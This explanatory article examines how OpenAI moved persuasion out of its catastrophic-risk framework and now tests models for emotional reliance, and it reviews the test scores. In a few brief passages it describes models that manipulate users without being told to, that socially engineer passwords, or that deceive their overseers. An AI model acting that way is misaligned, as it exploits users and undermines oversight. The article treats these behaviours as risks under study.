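# Manipulation and emotional reliance: catastrophic-risk frameworks or product safety?

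## What are the two kinds of safety regime, and what are manipulation and emotional reliance?

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its policy on catastrophic risks when it published version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In October 2025 it added emotional reliance on its chatbot, ChatGPT, to its standard safety tests for new models, as it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). These decisions raise the question of whether harms that arise in conversation belong with biological and cyber threats in a catastrophic-risk policy, in ordinary product safety, or partly in each.

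### How a catastrophic-risk framework works

A catastrophic-risk framework, also called a frontier safety framework, is a published policy in which an AI developer specifies the safeguards it must have in place when its models have dangerous capabilities. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, developers with such frameworks identify the capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose severe risk, check whether their models have reached those levels, and prepare countermeasures in advance, with outside help where appropriate.

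OpenAI deliberately limits its framework to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The rest of its safety work covers lesser harms.

Biology is the easiest case to follow. OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how an AI system would help them. The lower of its two biological thresholds concerns a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon but lacks the expertise. OpenAI fears that terrorist attacks with such weapons would become more likely and more frequent.

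OpenAI derives its High capability threshold from this threat model. A model reaches it if it can give that novice meaningful help beyond what unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would provide. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found in 2021 does not reach this threshold, however alarming its answers look. The higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement.

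Evaluators then test the model. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and tests whether the model can supply the critical information at each, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Automated tests come first, and if the results are unclear, slower and costlier work can follow, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, which considers the test scores but is not bound by them when it judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

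OpenAI can release a model that crosses the High threshold only once it has adequate safeguards. The company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor use to catch people who get around the refusals, or restrict access to users it trusts. It must also secure the model itself. Staff write a report on how the harm could still happen, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, and how well each one performed in testing. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or call for stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, the safeguards must be in place during development.

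In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI calls an area that it measures at every covered release a Tracked Category. Version 2 of its framework has three (biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), and an area must meet five criteria to join them. Areas that don't meet those criteria but could contribute to severe harm, such as nuclear and radiological capabilities, are Research Categories, which OpenAI studies further. Persuasion went into neither group. Google calls its own main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, its staff trace the main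 foreseeable paths to severe harm and identify the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them.

Frameworks of this kind began as voluntary company policy, and some governments now expect them. Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI commit to much the same process. They identify the risks, analyse each one, decide whether it is acceptable, and use those decisions to determine whether to proceed. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

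For that reason OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is easily confused with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) published it in May 2026 to show how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Persuasion is no longer in the Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to manage the risks it considers gravest, but the newer document lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It sets out graded risk levels for the other three but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

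### How product safety works

"Product safety" is a descriptive term here, not a formal OpenAI label. It covers both the steps a company takes to protect its users and the laws that protect them.

The company's share starts with rules of behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public statement of how its models should act. In October 2025 OpenAI made some of these rules more explicit, including the rules that a model should respect and support a user's real-world relationships and should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress. Other rules apply to customers. For instance, OpenAI forbids the use of its tools for political campaigning and investigates accounts it suspects of running influence operations.

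Engineers need rules in a form they can use to train and test models. For sensitive conversations, OpenAI says its staff first map the kinds of harm and write detailed guides to good and bad responses, then look for ways to measure how often the bad ones occur. Outside clinicians review the definitions. The company retrains the model or changes the product, measures again, and repeats the cycle where the results fall short.

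Some of the measurements become part of baseline safety testing, the behaviour tests that OpenAI runs on new models before release. OpenAI reports the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its safety tests. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the baseline tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

Some of the protections are product features. OpenAI has widened access to crisis hotlines within ChatGPT, added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and begun to route some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. A break reminder protects a user without any change to the model, which is one reason to think this regime covers the whole product.

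The relevant law predates AI. Consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers or treat them unfairly, and public authorities enforce it. Liability law lets people claim compensation when a defective product or a company's negligence injures them. Neither requires a catastrophe, so someone scalded by a faulty kettle can sue the manufacturer even if every other kettle it sold works. Courts and legislators are still working out how well these rules, written for products like kettles, fit chatbots.

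Some newer statutes combine both kinds of regime. The EU's AI Act is the basis for the code of practice and its duties on severe risk, but it also bans certain kinds of AI system. Verdict, a technology news site, gives behaviour-manipulation tools as an example.

### Persuasion, manipulation and emotional reliance

Persuasion means changing a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication, by fair or unfair means. A friend who compares the running costs of two cars and talks you out of the more expensive one has persuaded you, and so has an advertisement that made you want it. A chatbot that talks a smoker into seeing a doctor is also persuading, in a way most people would welcome.

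Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. For example, a salesman might tell anxious new parents, without evidence, that any car seat but the most expensive will put their baby in danger. Writing for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) contrasts an AI model that gives a person facts to help them make a sound decision about their health with one that uses fear to push them into a bad decision.

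King's definition of harmful manipulation requires both an unfair method and a harmful choice that results from it. The two usually occur together, but a chatbot that invents statistics to frighten someone into quitting smoking has manipulated that person, arguably to their benefit. Most people would still object, because the person never had the chance to weigh the truth. The broader definition, which requires only an unfair method, covers this case, but King's does not.

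Catastrophic-risk documents define manipulation more narrowly still, because they also require scale. Google's threshold applies only to models that can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. OpenAI's document for regulators describes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A single pushy sales conversation would count as manipulation in everyday speech but would fall well short of either description.

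Emotional reliance is attachment to an AI system at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Fondness or frequent use alone does not qualify. A student who has stopped answering friends' messages because the chatbot is easier company may well be reliant in this sense, while a woman who talks over a bad day with ChatGPT and then goes out to dinner with her sister is not. OpenAI draws a similar distinction between healthy engagement and "exclusive attachment to the model", and gives the example of a user who says they prefer talking to AI over real people. In OpenAI's preferred reply, ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to supplement other people and not to replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

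Interaction-level harm is the wider term. It means harm to a user that arises from conversation with the model, as opposed to harm from something that a person builds or attacks with the model's help. A man who falls ill because a chatbot encouraged him to stop taking his prescribed medicine has suffered interaction-level harm. The other kind of harm can reach people who have never used a chatbot, such as the victims of a biological weapon.

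Interaction-level harm and manipulation overlap only partly. If a political operative has a model write ten thousand misleading posts, the people who read them are targets of manipulation, but any harm to them is not interaction-level because they never talked to the model. Emotional reliance grows out of conversation with the model, so any harm it causes is interaction-level.

### Who intends the harm

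Manipulation can come from a person who uses the model or from the model's own conduct. In the simplest case, a fraudster tells a chatbot to befriend pensioners and frighten them into moving their savings. The model does what its user wants, so the developer has to make it refuse and find the fraudster's account, much as it would with biological misuse. Google takes this view and classifies harmful manipulation as misuse in its framework.

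But a model might also manipulate people when nobody has told it to. A chatbot told only to help customers keep a subscription might start making them feel guilty about leaving. No criminal is involved here, so the remedy is to change how the company trains the model and what goals it sets. King describes tests in which researchers explicitly told a model to manipulate people, and others in which they gave it no such instruction.

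Emotional reliance can develop without anyone intending it. A lonely person finds that the chatbot is patient and available at three in the morning, and returns the next night. Over some months this habit may damage the user's friendships, even though the company only wanted to make a pleasant product and the user only wanted someone to talk to. A company could also design for attachment deliberately, and a manipulative model could deepen it, for example by pleading with a user not to log off. But because reliance doesn't require intent, a safeguard designed to detect bad actors will miss many cases.

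### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when someone pushes it to its limit, and its propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. A model may be able to write a letter frightening enough to make an old man empty his bank account, but hardly ever try to frighten people. To measure the capability, researchers would ask for the most effective letter the model can produce and see how strongly it affects readers. To measure the propensity, they would hold normal conversations with the model about savings and count how often it uses fear to persuade.

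Catastrophic-risk frameworks mostly measure capability. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, OpenAI tests for its biological and cyber thresholds with a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It runs this version at its most powerful settings and with the best supporting software available. The company treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better technique.

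Baseline tests mostly measure propensity, so evaluators want to see the model refuse or gently change direction, and removing that behavior would defeat the purpose of the test. OpenAI picks conversations that are likely to draw out a bad response rather than sampling everyday use at random, so the failure rate in a test is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT fails in an average chat.

The two regimes partly overlap. Google considers propensities when it assesses misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The EU code also directs developers to look beyond capabilities, and CSET cites a model's tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact.

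For emotional reliance, it is hard even to say which capability an evaluator would look for. The ability to hold a warm and patient conversation is much of what people value in a chatbot, but it can also feed an unhealthy attachment. A test can examine how the model uses that ability, for instance when a user says they no longer see the point of other people.

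## Why did OpenAI take persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework?

In the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), OpenAI promised to track four catastrophic risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### How OpenAI rated persuasion in 2023

OpenAI was worried that AI might make strong persuasion much easier to produce. Such persuasion is rare because it usually takes a person a lot of effort, as in a one-to-one conversation with a voter or a highly polished podcast. A model that is equally persuasive can repeat it with almost no human effort. OpenAI therefore rated each model by the most effective kind of human persuasion it could equal.

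A model rated Low was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A model rated Medium could be as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or as a conversation with a randomly chosen person. OpenAI compared a Medium model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which could help a get-out-the-vote campaign or a gang of scammers.

A model rated High would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". The definition gives no example of such a person. OpenAI feared that a model at this level could dramatically affect elections. A model rated Critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI called this a superhuman threat and thought someone could use such a model to control nation-states or extract secrets.

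These ratings limited what OpenAI could release. Under the 2023 rules, it could deploy a model only if the model scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and it had to stop developing any model that still scored Critical. OpenAI published results under the framework for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. If OpenAI followed its own rule, none of them was rated above Medium for persuasion at release.

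OpenAI also had a broader reason to track persuasion, which can be one step towards a catastrophe even if it would not cause one by itself. OpenAI described the four categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. It included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) in the persuasion category. For example, a model might talk an engineer into revealing a password that could then be used in a serious cyberattack.

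OpenAI acknowledged that its levels for persuasion and the other categories were speculative, and expected to refine them as research progressed. In April 2025 it removed the persuasion levels.

### The test for inclusion in version 2

Version 2 defines the harm it covers more strictly. In 2023, OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". The 2025 definition of severe harm keeps the financial figure but replaces "many individuals" with thousands of people. OpenAI says it set this high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

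This definition works best for harms that can be measured in deaths or money, such as those from a pandemic or an attack on the power grid. But the dangers OpenAI had linked to persuasion in 2023 were mostly political. A foreign government that used a chatbot to swing an election might do enormous damage to a country without killing anyone or causing a financial loss that anyone could estimate.

A capability must also meet five criteria before OpenAI will make it a Tracked Category:

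- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: There is a plausible account of how someone, or the model itself, could use the capability to cause harm on the scale of the definition.
- Net new: Without frontier AI, nobody could produce the same outcome at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker, using tools such as those available in 2021.
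- Instantaneous or irremediable: People feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it from then on.

OpenAI says Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* partly informed these criteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, traces the fifth criterion to Meta.

### What OpenAI said about persuasion

OpenAI explains the decision in a single paragraph, which ends with the claim that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The company doesn't say which criterion they fail. It gives more specific reasons for the other changes it made at the same time. It gave AI self-improvement its own category because that risk is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the Research Categories partly because much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody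 can fully study the risk outside classified settings.

Mowshowitz looked for the missing reason and found only one technical explanation, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He thinks OpenAI sees the dangers of persuasion as ordinary problems that people can correct after they appear.

OpenAI's wording suggests instead that it doubted persuasion would cause harm on the scale the framework requires. In the final sentence, OpenAI says that the framework covers only risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms", and it refers the reader to the footnote about thousands of casualties. The Research Categories can include slow or reversible dangers, so if OpenAI left persuasion out of them too, the scale of harm was probably the reason. But this is only an inference, because OpenAI has discretion over which risks to monitor.

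OpenAI also says that many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its own work, it cites its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry coalition that develops a technical standard for recording where a piece of media came from, and its support for bills in Florida and California on the provenance of AI content. Such measures could help a voter recognise a fake video of a candidate, but they would do much less for someone who spends an hour arguing about politics with ChatGPT, because that person already knows that a machine wrote the replies.

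OpenAI adds that it continues to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. Six months before it added emotional reliance to its baseline tests, OpenAI was already treating models' ability to persuade people and form relationships with them as related subjects, and had placed both outside the framework.

Some parts of the old persuasion category survive under other names. The Research Category for long-range autonomy covers models that carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, including social engineering when needed. Another Research Category, Undermining Safeguards, covers models that deceive the people or systems overseeing them. OpenAI therefore still studies persuasion as a possible step in an attack by the model itself, but it no longer tries to rate how well a model can change people's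 minds in general.

### Where the work went

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post announcing version 2, lists three ways the company would handle persuasion from then on.

OpenAI says its Model Spec prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views. It can train a model to follow this rule and refuse requests for messages designed to deceive voters. OpenAI also bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. This ban covers honest persuasion as well as manipulation, so a campaign would break it by using those products to write an accurate leaflet about its candidate's tax policy.

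The last is investigating misuse, including influence operations, in which an organised group secretly tries to shape public opinion. OpenAI has continued this work, and its *Safety* news page lists a report from 8 October 2026 on disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations.

None of these measures requires OpenAI to find out how persuasive a new model is before releasing it. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that the company would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. The first model launched under version 2 was o3, according to OpenAI's system card.

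### The case against the decision

Mowshowitz had praised OpenAI for including persuasion in 2023, when similar policies at other companies left it out. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, and that OpenAI could deal with Medium risks elsewhere. But he argues that, even with advance warning, society could not cope with a model at the top of the scale, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. He thinks even a model rated High would be too dangerous for OpenAI to leave to others.

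Mowshowitz also disputes the idea that people could correct the harm later. He accepts the reasoning behind the fifth criterion, that a company has less need to prepare for a harm people can deal with once it begins, but he argues that persuasion might remove their wish to deal with it. If a model convinced millions of people that it was trustworthy and that its critics were lying, those people could in theory stop using it or ask the government to restrict it, but they would no longer want to. He thinks this problem would begin well below the Critical level.

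This is a good argument against waiting for visible damage. But it depends on future models becoming far more persuasive than any person, and Mowshowitz offers no evidence that they will. He replies that a company should measure a risk long before it becomes a problem, because otherwise it may notice too late. The old scale would have helped. Mowshowitz had used it to rate GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, at about 1.5 for persuasion, where 1 was Low and 4 was Critical. In version 2, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels from every category because, it said, they played no part in how it operated the framework. For persuasion it also removed High and Critical, so the framework no longer gives outsiders a scale for tracking how persuasive models are becoming.

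Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, told Fortune that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to some people, such as children, those who know little about AI, and those living under authoritarian governments. Her point is important for product safety, but it doesn't show that OpenAI misapplied its criteria, since the framework leaves lesser harms to other safety work. To bring Radsch's examples into the framework, OpenAI would have to show that they add up to harm on the scale the framework covers, or change the definition.

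Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. That is possible, since persuasive models have commercial uses, but he gave no evidence.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to it. Her criticism of the timing applies even if OpenAI's criteria are reasonable. Under the 2023 rules, a model that reached High for persuasion would have needed safeguards that brought its score down to Medium before release. OpenAI removed the category before any release had publicly tested that rule.

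### The case for the decision

Not everyone outside OpenAI objected. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, thought OpenAI might be shifting from treating persuasion as a core risk to leaving it to regulators or its own usage policies. He noted that how persuasive AI is in politics was still contested.

An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously defended the decision more directly. He thought it reasonable for OpenAI to handle disinformation and similar misuse through its terms of service. He pointed out that persuasion is hard to test before release, and that it is vaguer and more ambivalent than the risk of AI helping someone make a chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

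Persuasion was hard to test against the 2023 levels. An expert can tell evaluators whether a model's laboratory advice is right. But to find out whether a model has reached High for persuasion, they would have to compare it with someone who can change public opinion across a whole country, which no laboratory experiment can reproduce. Researchers could measure how much a conversation shifts the opinions of a few hundred volunteers, but they would then have to guess how the same model would affect an election, where rival campaigns, newspapers and families are all trying to persuade the same people.

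Persuasion also differs from weapons because it can help people as well as harm them. Goldman and Kahn cite researchers at Cornell and MIT who found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories. A model that did this well would score highly on a test of persuasion. OpenAI can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens without making it much less useful to other users, but a model trained never to change anyone's mind would struggle to explain why a patient should finish a course of antibiotics.

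A more general argument for keeping the framework narrow is that a company that must prepare safeguards for a long list of risks may do each one badly. Staff may also stop taking a threshold seriously if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Even some critics liked the new structure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review that doubts that the new text commits OpenAI to much, still finds it clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together.

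These arguments support removing the 2023 thresholds better than they support removing persuasion from the framework altogether. A risk can be serious even if it is hard to measure, and OpenAI created the Research Categories partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. In April 2025, OpenAI itself relied on its definition of severe harm and did not say that persuasion was too difficult to test.

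It came closer to doing so in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. OpenAI says there that many risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, are best addressed by monitoring after release and similar measures, rather than by testing the model beforehand. This is sensible for influence operations, because a single misleading post looks much like any other, and investigators may recognise a campaign only when they see hundreds of accounts pushing the same message. It is a weaker answer to Mowshowitz, who fears a model so persuasive that the company would want to know about it before anyone started talking to it.

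### What has changed since

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons. OpenAI's models had been involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI wants the new version to combine its work on monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment. The announcement does not mention persuasion or manipulation.

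OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework yet. When it placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 version, which said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The safety posts listed on its website from 7 October to 9 November do not include a new version. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and guards against misuse after release.

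Persuasion therefore remains outside the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) dates most of the document to 2023, but the current list of categories is from April 2025, so any account that still includes persuasion is out of date. OpenAI no longer gives the subject much prominence. In an August 2026 post about Astra, it recalled that it had first published the framework well before models approached their present biological, chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. The post left out persuasion, one of the original four categories.

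The Model Spec has changed more recently. Its scope was already wider than the framework's, since one goal of the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is to prevent models from causing serious harm "to users or others", with no minimum number of victims. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI released a new version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

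Human agency is the value most relevant to manipulation. The news outlet CNA reports that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. A chatbot that frightened a user into a decision would clearly go against this. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version adds principles meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act. It also tells models not to adopt a point of view just because they think the user wants to hear it.

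The Model Spec also has a more direct rule. In an earlier version, which the Chinese developer site CSDN reposted, OpenAI promises not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic life. This is one of the red lines, which OpenAI places above its other rules. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. He also notes that the new version lists "third-party manipulation" among the things that can go wrong, but this seems to refer to outsiders feeding the model harmful instructions, not to the manipulation of people.

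The word "targeted" makes this red line broader than anything OpenAI wrote about persuasion in the 2023 framework, because it could apply to the manipulation of a single person. But the red line is a rule about conduct, and OpenAI can adopt it without measuring what a model could do if someone got around it. The company also says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, and it is exploring training methods that might bring them closer.

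## How does OpenAI test its models for emotional reliance?

OpenAI no longer rates how persuasive its models are, but it tests how they treat users who seem too attached to them. It announced this emotional reliance test on 27 October 2025, along with a test for mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, which covers signs of psychosis, mania and isolated delusions. OpenAI said it did not focus on depression because its existing work on suicide and self-harm addressed the most acute cases. The company has since published emotional reliance scores for every generation of its chat models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

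### How the test works

OpenAI bases the test on a taxonomy, its written guide to good and bad replies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the company's wider work on sensitive conversations. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated replies from different models, and others commented on OpenAI's general approach.

The company also assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which the user shows signs of emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), its test conversations on sensitive subjects are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models. Suppose a woman has spent an hour telling ChatGPT that her friends bore her, and an older model has replied that it understands her better than they do. The model under test writes the next reply and fails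 if it continues in the same tone.

Another AI model checks whether the new reply breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. OpenAI calls the share of replies that break no policy "not_unsafe". A score of 0.9 means that nine in ten replies passed.

This score does not measure how good a reply is. If the woman says she has cancelled dinner with a friend to keep chatting, a curt instruction to see a therapist might well pass, though few people would call it a good answer. Mowshowitz similarly complains in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental health tests measure only whether the model violated policy.

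OpenAI reports the emotional reliance result in the same table as hate speech, extremism and sexual content, so it treats a reply that encourages unhealthy attachment as something its models must not write. It reports its assessments under the Preparedness Framework separately. For *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card update from August, OpenAI ran its behaviour tests at each model's lowest reasoning setting, which reflects the vast majority of use. It tests for dangerous capabilities at maximum effort.

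Outsiders can't inspect the conversations or the grader. In a blog post on the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, Simon Willison found "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain beyond their category names.

### The October 2025 results

In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and the October version scored 0.976. The older model therefore broke the policy in about half of the test conversations, while the newer one broke it in about 1 in 40. Apart from the new mental health test, no other category in the table improved by more than 0.125.

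Part of this improvement comes from how OpenAI built the test. It chose cases that its existing models were handling badly, then ran the August model on them. This selection probably exaggerates the improvement as well as lowering the August model's score, because the test would contain few conversations that the August model handled well and the October model might handle worse.

But selection can't explain all of the improvement, because the October model replied acceptably in almost all of these conversations. OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of its rules on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in live use than with the August model.

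Both measurements depend on OpenAI's own judgement. The company wrote the policy and set up the grader, and it used the same written guides to teach the model and track its performance. The results are good evidence that the model learned OpenAI's rules, but much weaker evidence that the rules are right.

The clinicians provide a partial check. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, they found 42% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI gives the sample size as 507, which appears to be the number of replies, not of clinicians or users. The sample sizes for emotional reliance, mental health and suicide add up to 1,814, which matches the "more than 1,800" replies that OpenAI says the clinicians reviewed.

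OpenAI did not publish the rates behind the 42%, but they were probably much higher than the October model's 2.4% failure rate on the automated test. If the clinicians had also objected to 2.4% of that model's replies, they would have objected to only about 4% of GPT-4o's, which seems too few for conversations that OpenAI picked because they were difficult. The clinicians may have seen different conversations from those in the test, and an answer can be undesirable without breaking a policy. Even so, the test score of 0.976 does not measure the share of replies that a psychologist would approve.

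OpenAI found that its experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time across the three subjects. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so the experts clearly shared some standards, but they still disagreed about roughly one reply in four. If a widower says ChatGPT is the only one he can talk to since his wife died, one psychologist might want the model to suggest a bereavement group straight away, while another might think he first needs someone to listen. The automated grader has to mark the reply as desirable or not even in such cases, and OpenAI did not publish how often its grades matched the clinicians' judgments.

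### GPT-5.1 and live measurements

OpenAI released its next scores on 12 November 2025, with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 Instant, a conversational model that usually answers quickly, scored 0.945 for emotional reliance, down from 0.986 for the October version of GPT-5. OpenAI called this a slight regression, but the share of failed replies rose about fourfold, from 1.4% to 5.5%. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons for longer, scored 0.785, down from 0.812 for its predecessor.

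The scores of the older models had also changed. The August version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had scored at 0.507 two weeks earlier, now scored 0.688. OpenAI did not explain the difference. It still labeled the model as the August version, so the most likely cause is a change in the test conversations or the grader. The new figures reduce the improvement between August and October from 47 points out of 100 to 30.

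OpenAI also compared the models in live use through A/B tests, in which some users receive a new model while others keep the old one, and counted undesired replies. Instant again did slightly worse than the October model, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the result. OpenAI had high confidence that Thinking did better than its predecessor, even though it had done worse on the test.

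Both results can be right. The test consists of long conversations that have already gone wrong, and most users never have one. A model could become better at ordinary conversations about loneliness and worse at the extreme ones. But the difference between the results makes it hard to say whether GPT-5.1 Thinking was an improvement. Live measurement reflects what users experience, but a small trial can miss rare failures that the test is better at finding.

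OpenAI said it was still investigating both models' performance on emotional reliance. It had described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its earlier chat model. A more conversational chatbot could plausibly encourage attachment, but OpenAI did not connect this change to the lower score.

### Simulated users since March 2026

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported scores of 0.938 for the Instant model and 0.955 for the Thinking model. It then changed the test, because models were scoring too close to the maximum on some of its older tests to show further progress. The fixed conversations were also artificial, because the user's messages were already written and couldn't respond to what the new model wrote.

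In March 2026, with the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*, OpenAI introduced simulated users that react to each of the model's replies. If the model suggests phoning a sister, the simulated user might answer that her sister never listens, then press the model to admit that it is the better friend. The grader now checks every reply, not just the last one.

GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.992 on the replacement test. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.985 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and GPT-5.5 scored 0.981 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Scores were close to the maximum from the start, so the test could show a decline more easily than an improvement.

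Performance may have declined in May. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 Instant, compared with 0.995 for GPT-5.3 Instant. The share of bad replies was about seven times as high, but OpenAI said the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. That may be correct, but it also means the test cannot reliably detect a change of this size. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users.

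Two later updates to GPT-5.5 Instant raised its score to 0.988 and 0.989. In August, OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 0.961 and 0.965. OpenAI considered Sol's result largely comparable to its predecessor's and again found no increase in bad replies in live use. It said it would investigate why its tests and live measurements differed.

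The table gives the first score that OpenAI published for each model on each test, with later revisions in brackets.

| Model | Fixed conversations, last reply scored | Simulated users, every reply scored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 0.507 (later 0.688) | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 0.976 (later 0.986) | – |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.812 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 | 0.945 (later 0.976) |
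| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.785 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.938 | 0.952 (later 0.992) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | 0.992 (later 0.995, then 0.987) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.981 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, at launch | – | 0.963 (later 0.965) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 update | – | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | – | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | – | 0.965 |

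The revisions are a reason to be cautious about small differences between scores. Between March and May 2026, the score for GPT-5.2 Instant rose by 0.040, more than the gap between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI says it tests the latest version of each older model, and that its policies, graders and conversations change over time. It therefore advises readers not to compare scores from different system cards directly.

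The switch to simulated users also changed what the score means. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0.961 means that about 4% of its replies broke a policy, but the share of conversations with at least one bad reply could be much higher. If each conversation had 20 replies and failures occurred at random, that share would be more than half. The real share is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster in the worst conversations. OpenAI doesn't say how long the conversations are, so outsiders can't calculate the share.

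### Bad replies in ordinary use

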